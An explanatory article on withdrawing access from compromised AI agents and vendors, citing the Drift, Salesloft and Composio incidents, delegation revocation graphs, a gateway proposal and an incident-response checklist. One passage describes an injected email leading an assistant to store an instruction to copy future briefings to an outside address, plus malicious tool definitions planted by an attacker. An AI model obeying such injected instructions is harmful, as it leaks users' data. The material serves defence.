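Intruders can also create new credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that the Drift attacker created at least one new user account. Logs also contained unusual use of UpdateAccessKey, an AWS command that turns an access key on or off, which suggested an attempt to keep long-term access. A team that replaces every key on its old list would miss a new account, so it also has to check its systems for anything not on the list.

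### What an AI agent may still do

An agent can have work in progress when its access ends. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a second agent may continue a task after the first has changed its plan, and that a saved result can outlast access to its source. An agent may also retry an action because it never received confirmation that the first attempt worked.

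Suppose Marta's administrator cancels her assistant's Google grant at 9:00. At 8:55, the assistant had given five of her emails to another company's research agent and asked for a customer history. It had also scheduled a Slack message for noon. The research agent can carry on because it already has the emails. The Slack message will still go out because the assistant uses a separate token for Slack.

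When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, Clari/Salesloft assured customers that most of its AI agents would keep working with data they had already copied from Salesforce. There was no sign that anyone had compromised those agents, but if someone had, cutting the connection would not have taken the copied data away from the attacker.

Stored instructions can cause harm after a product is reconnected. An outsider's email might have led the assistant to save an instruction to copy every future briefing to an outside address. The instruction has no effect while the assistant lacks access, but it could take effect again as soon as Marta approves a new grant. In the Composio incident, the attacker registered malicious tool definitions, and revoking customers' tokens would not remove them.

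### Revocation through a chain of agents

Zhou and Zhang propose VERA, a system for withdrawing access that one agent has passed to another. It records delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each person or agent to the agent they have authorized. Withdrawing a delegation removes its arrow, but an agent that several others share keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of valid arrows leads to it.

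Suppose Marta authorizes her assistant, which authorizes a research agent. Her colleague Omar has authorized a sales agent that uses the same research agent. If Marta withdraws her permission, her assistant loses access, but the research agent can still work for Omar. That is sensible if Marta has just stopped using her assistant. But if someone has compromised the research agent, the company has to revoke every authorization leading to it, because the agent could keep working through any that remained.

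The graph also doesn't remove Marta's emails from the research agent's memory. Its reliability depends on its records, and every service has to be notified of a withdrawal and apply the same rules. This is hard within one company, and harder here because Marta's assistant and the research agent belong to different companies.

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending all of an agent's requests through a gateway. When an administrator revokes an agent's key, the gateway must immediately refuse it everywhere and log each refusal. The gateway also limits how many requests an agent can make. By default, an agent's changes remain drafts until a person approves them.

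Circumstances can change between approval and action, so the proposal includes an optional check. When the agent prepares an action, the gateway calculates a short fingerprint of the relevant data:

w = H(C(W(t, x)))

t is the tool, x is the content of the request, and W selects the data that matters, such as the current version of a customer's record. C puts the selection into a standard format, and H turns it into the fingerprint. The gateway repeats the calculation just before the action and blocks the action if the result has changed. If Marta approves an email at 9:00 and somebody corrects the customer's address at 11:00, the gateway can stop the email at noon, but only if W includes the address. The gateway also can't control text that two agents exchange without going through it.

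### Responding to a compromised AI vendor

A customer shouldn't wait to withdraw a vendor's access until the vendor confirms that the customer is affected. Hatz AI used Composio for some integrations. According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz AI was not affected, but late the same day it recommended that everyone replace their API keys and reset their connected accounts. Hatz AI disabled all its Composio integrations and revoked keys where it could.

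A company in Marta's employer's position could work in this order:

1. Block the application on every platform, so that users can't reconnect it, then cancel its grants.
2. Cancel API keys at the services that issued them, since the vendor often can't.
3. Stop the agent's running and scheduled tasks, and contact the operators of any other agents it has given work or data.
4. Save the platform's logs, the vendor's logs and the vendor's public notices.
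5. End the sessions of affected users, and look for accounts, keys and mail-forwarding rules that the intruder may have created.
6. Search the exposed data for secrets, replace them, and warn the owners of any that belong to other companies.
7. Reconnect only when the vendor can explain how the intruder got in and what it did to remove them. Use new credentials and narrower scopes, and check the agent's stored instructions first.

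The first three steps are the most urgent, and someone else can start saving logs at the same time. Logs can expire before a vendor discloses a breach. Microsoft's search tool covers at most 30 days of raw events, and Context.ai's disclosure came 19 to 49 days after it found the intruder. A vendor's notice can disappear too. NHIMG (2026) reported that Context.ai's statement was no longer on its website.

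The first step may also take more than one attempt. Mintlify reported that it had revoked its own credentials with Composio but had only "attempted" to revoke its customers' credentials. A company should check that each credential has stopped working before treating it as revoked.

### The cost of cutting off a tool

Disconnecting a product can disrupt the work of people who rely on it. While Salesloft's sales product was cut off from Salesforce, it couldn't record sales activity in Salesforce or import new records, and its forecasting pages were unavailable or out of date. Customers then had to reconcile the two sets of data before they could turn synchronization back on. The Drift chatbot was missing from customers' websites for 11 days. At Composio, new restrictions on internet addresses blocked some legitimate users whose address had changed or who were on a VPN.

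Suppose a day without Marta's assistant would cost her employer $10,000 in lost work, and a theft would cost $400,000. If disconnecting the assistant would prevent the whole $400,000 loss, it is worth doing when the chance of a theft is above 2.5 percent. If the thief has probably done half the damage already, disconnecting it would prevent only a $200,000 loss, so the threshold rises to 5 percent.

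Only about 0.3 percent of Composio's connections leaked, but nobody knew that on the first morning, and waiting would have been risky even at that rate for a customer with many connections. If a company had 400 connections and each had an independent 0.3 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaked would be about 70 percent. In practice, the leaks were concentrated in GitHub connections, so the risk depended heavily on what a customer had connected.

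A company can make disconnecting less disruptive by preparing for it. Marta's department could keep a template for taking notes by hand and turn the assistant off for an hour on a quiet afternoon. If the sales team can't find its customers' phone numbers during that hour, the company can fix the problem before it has to disconnect the assistant in an emergency.
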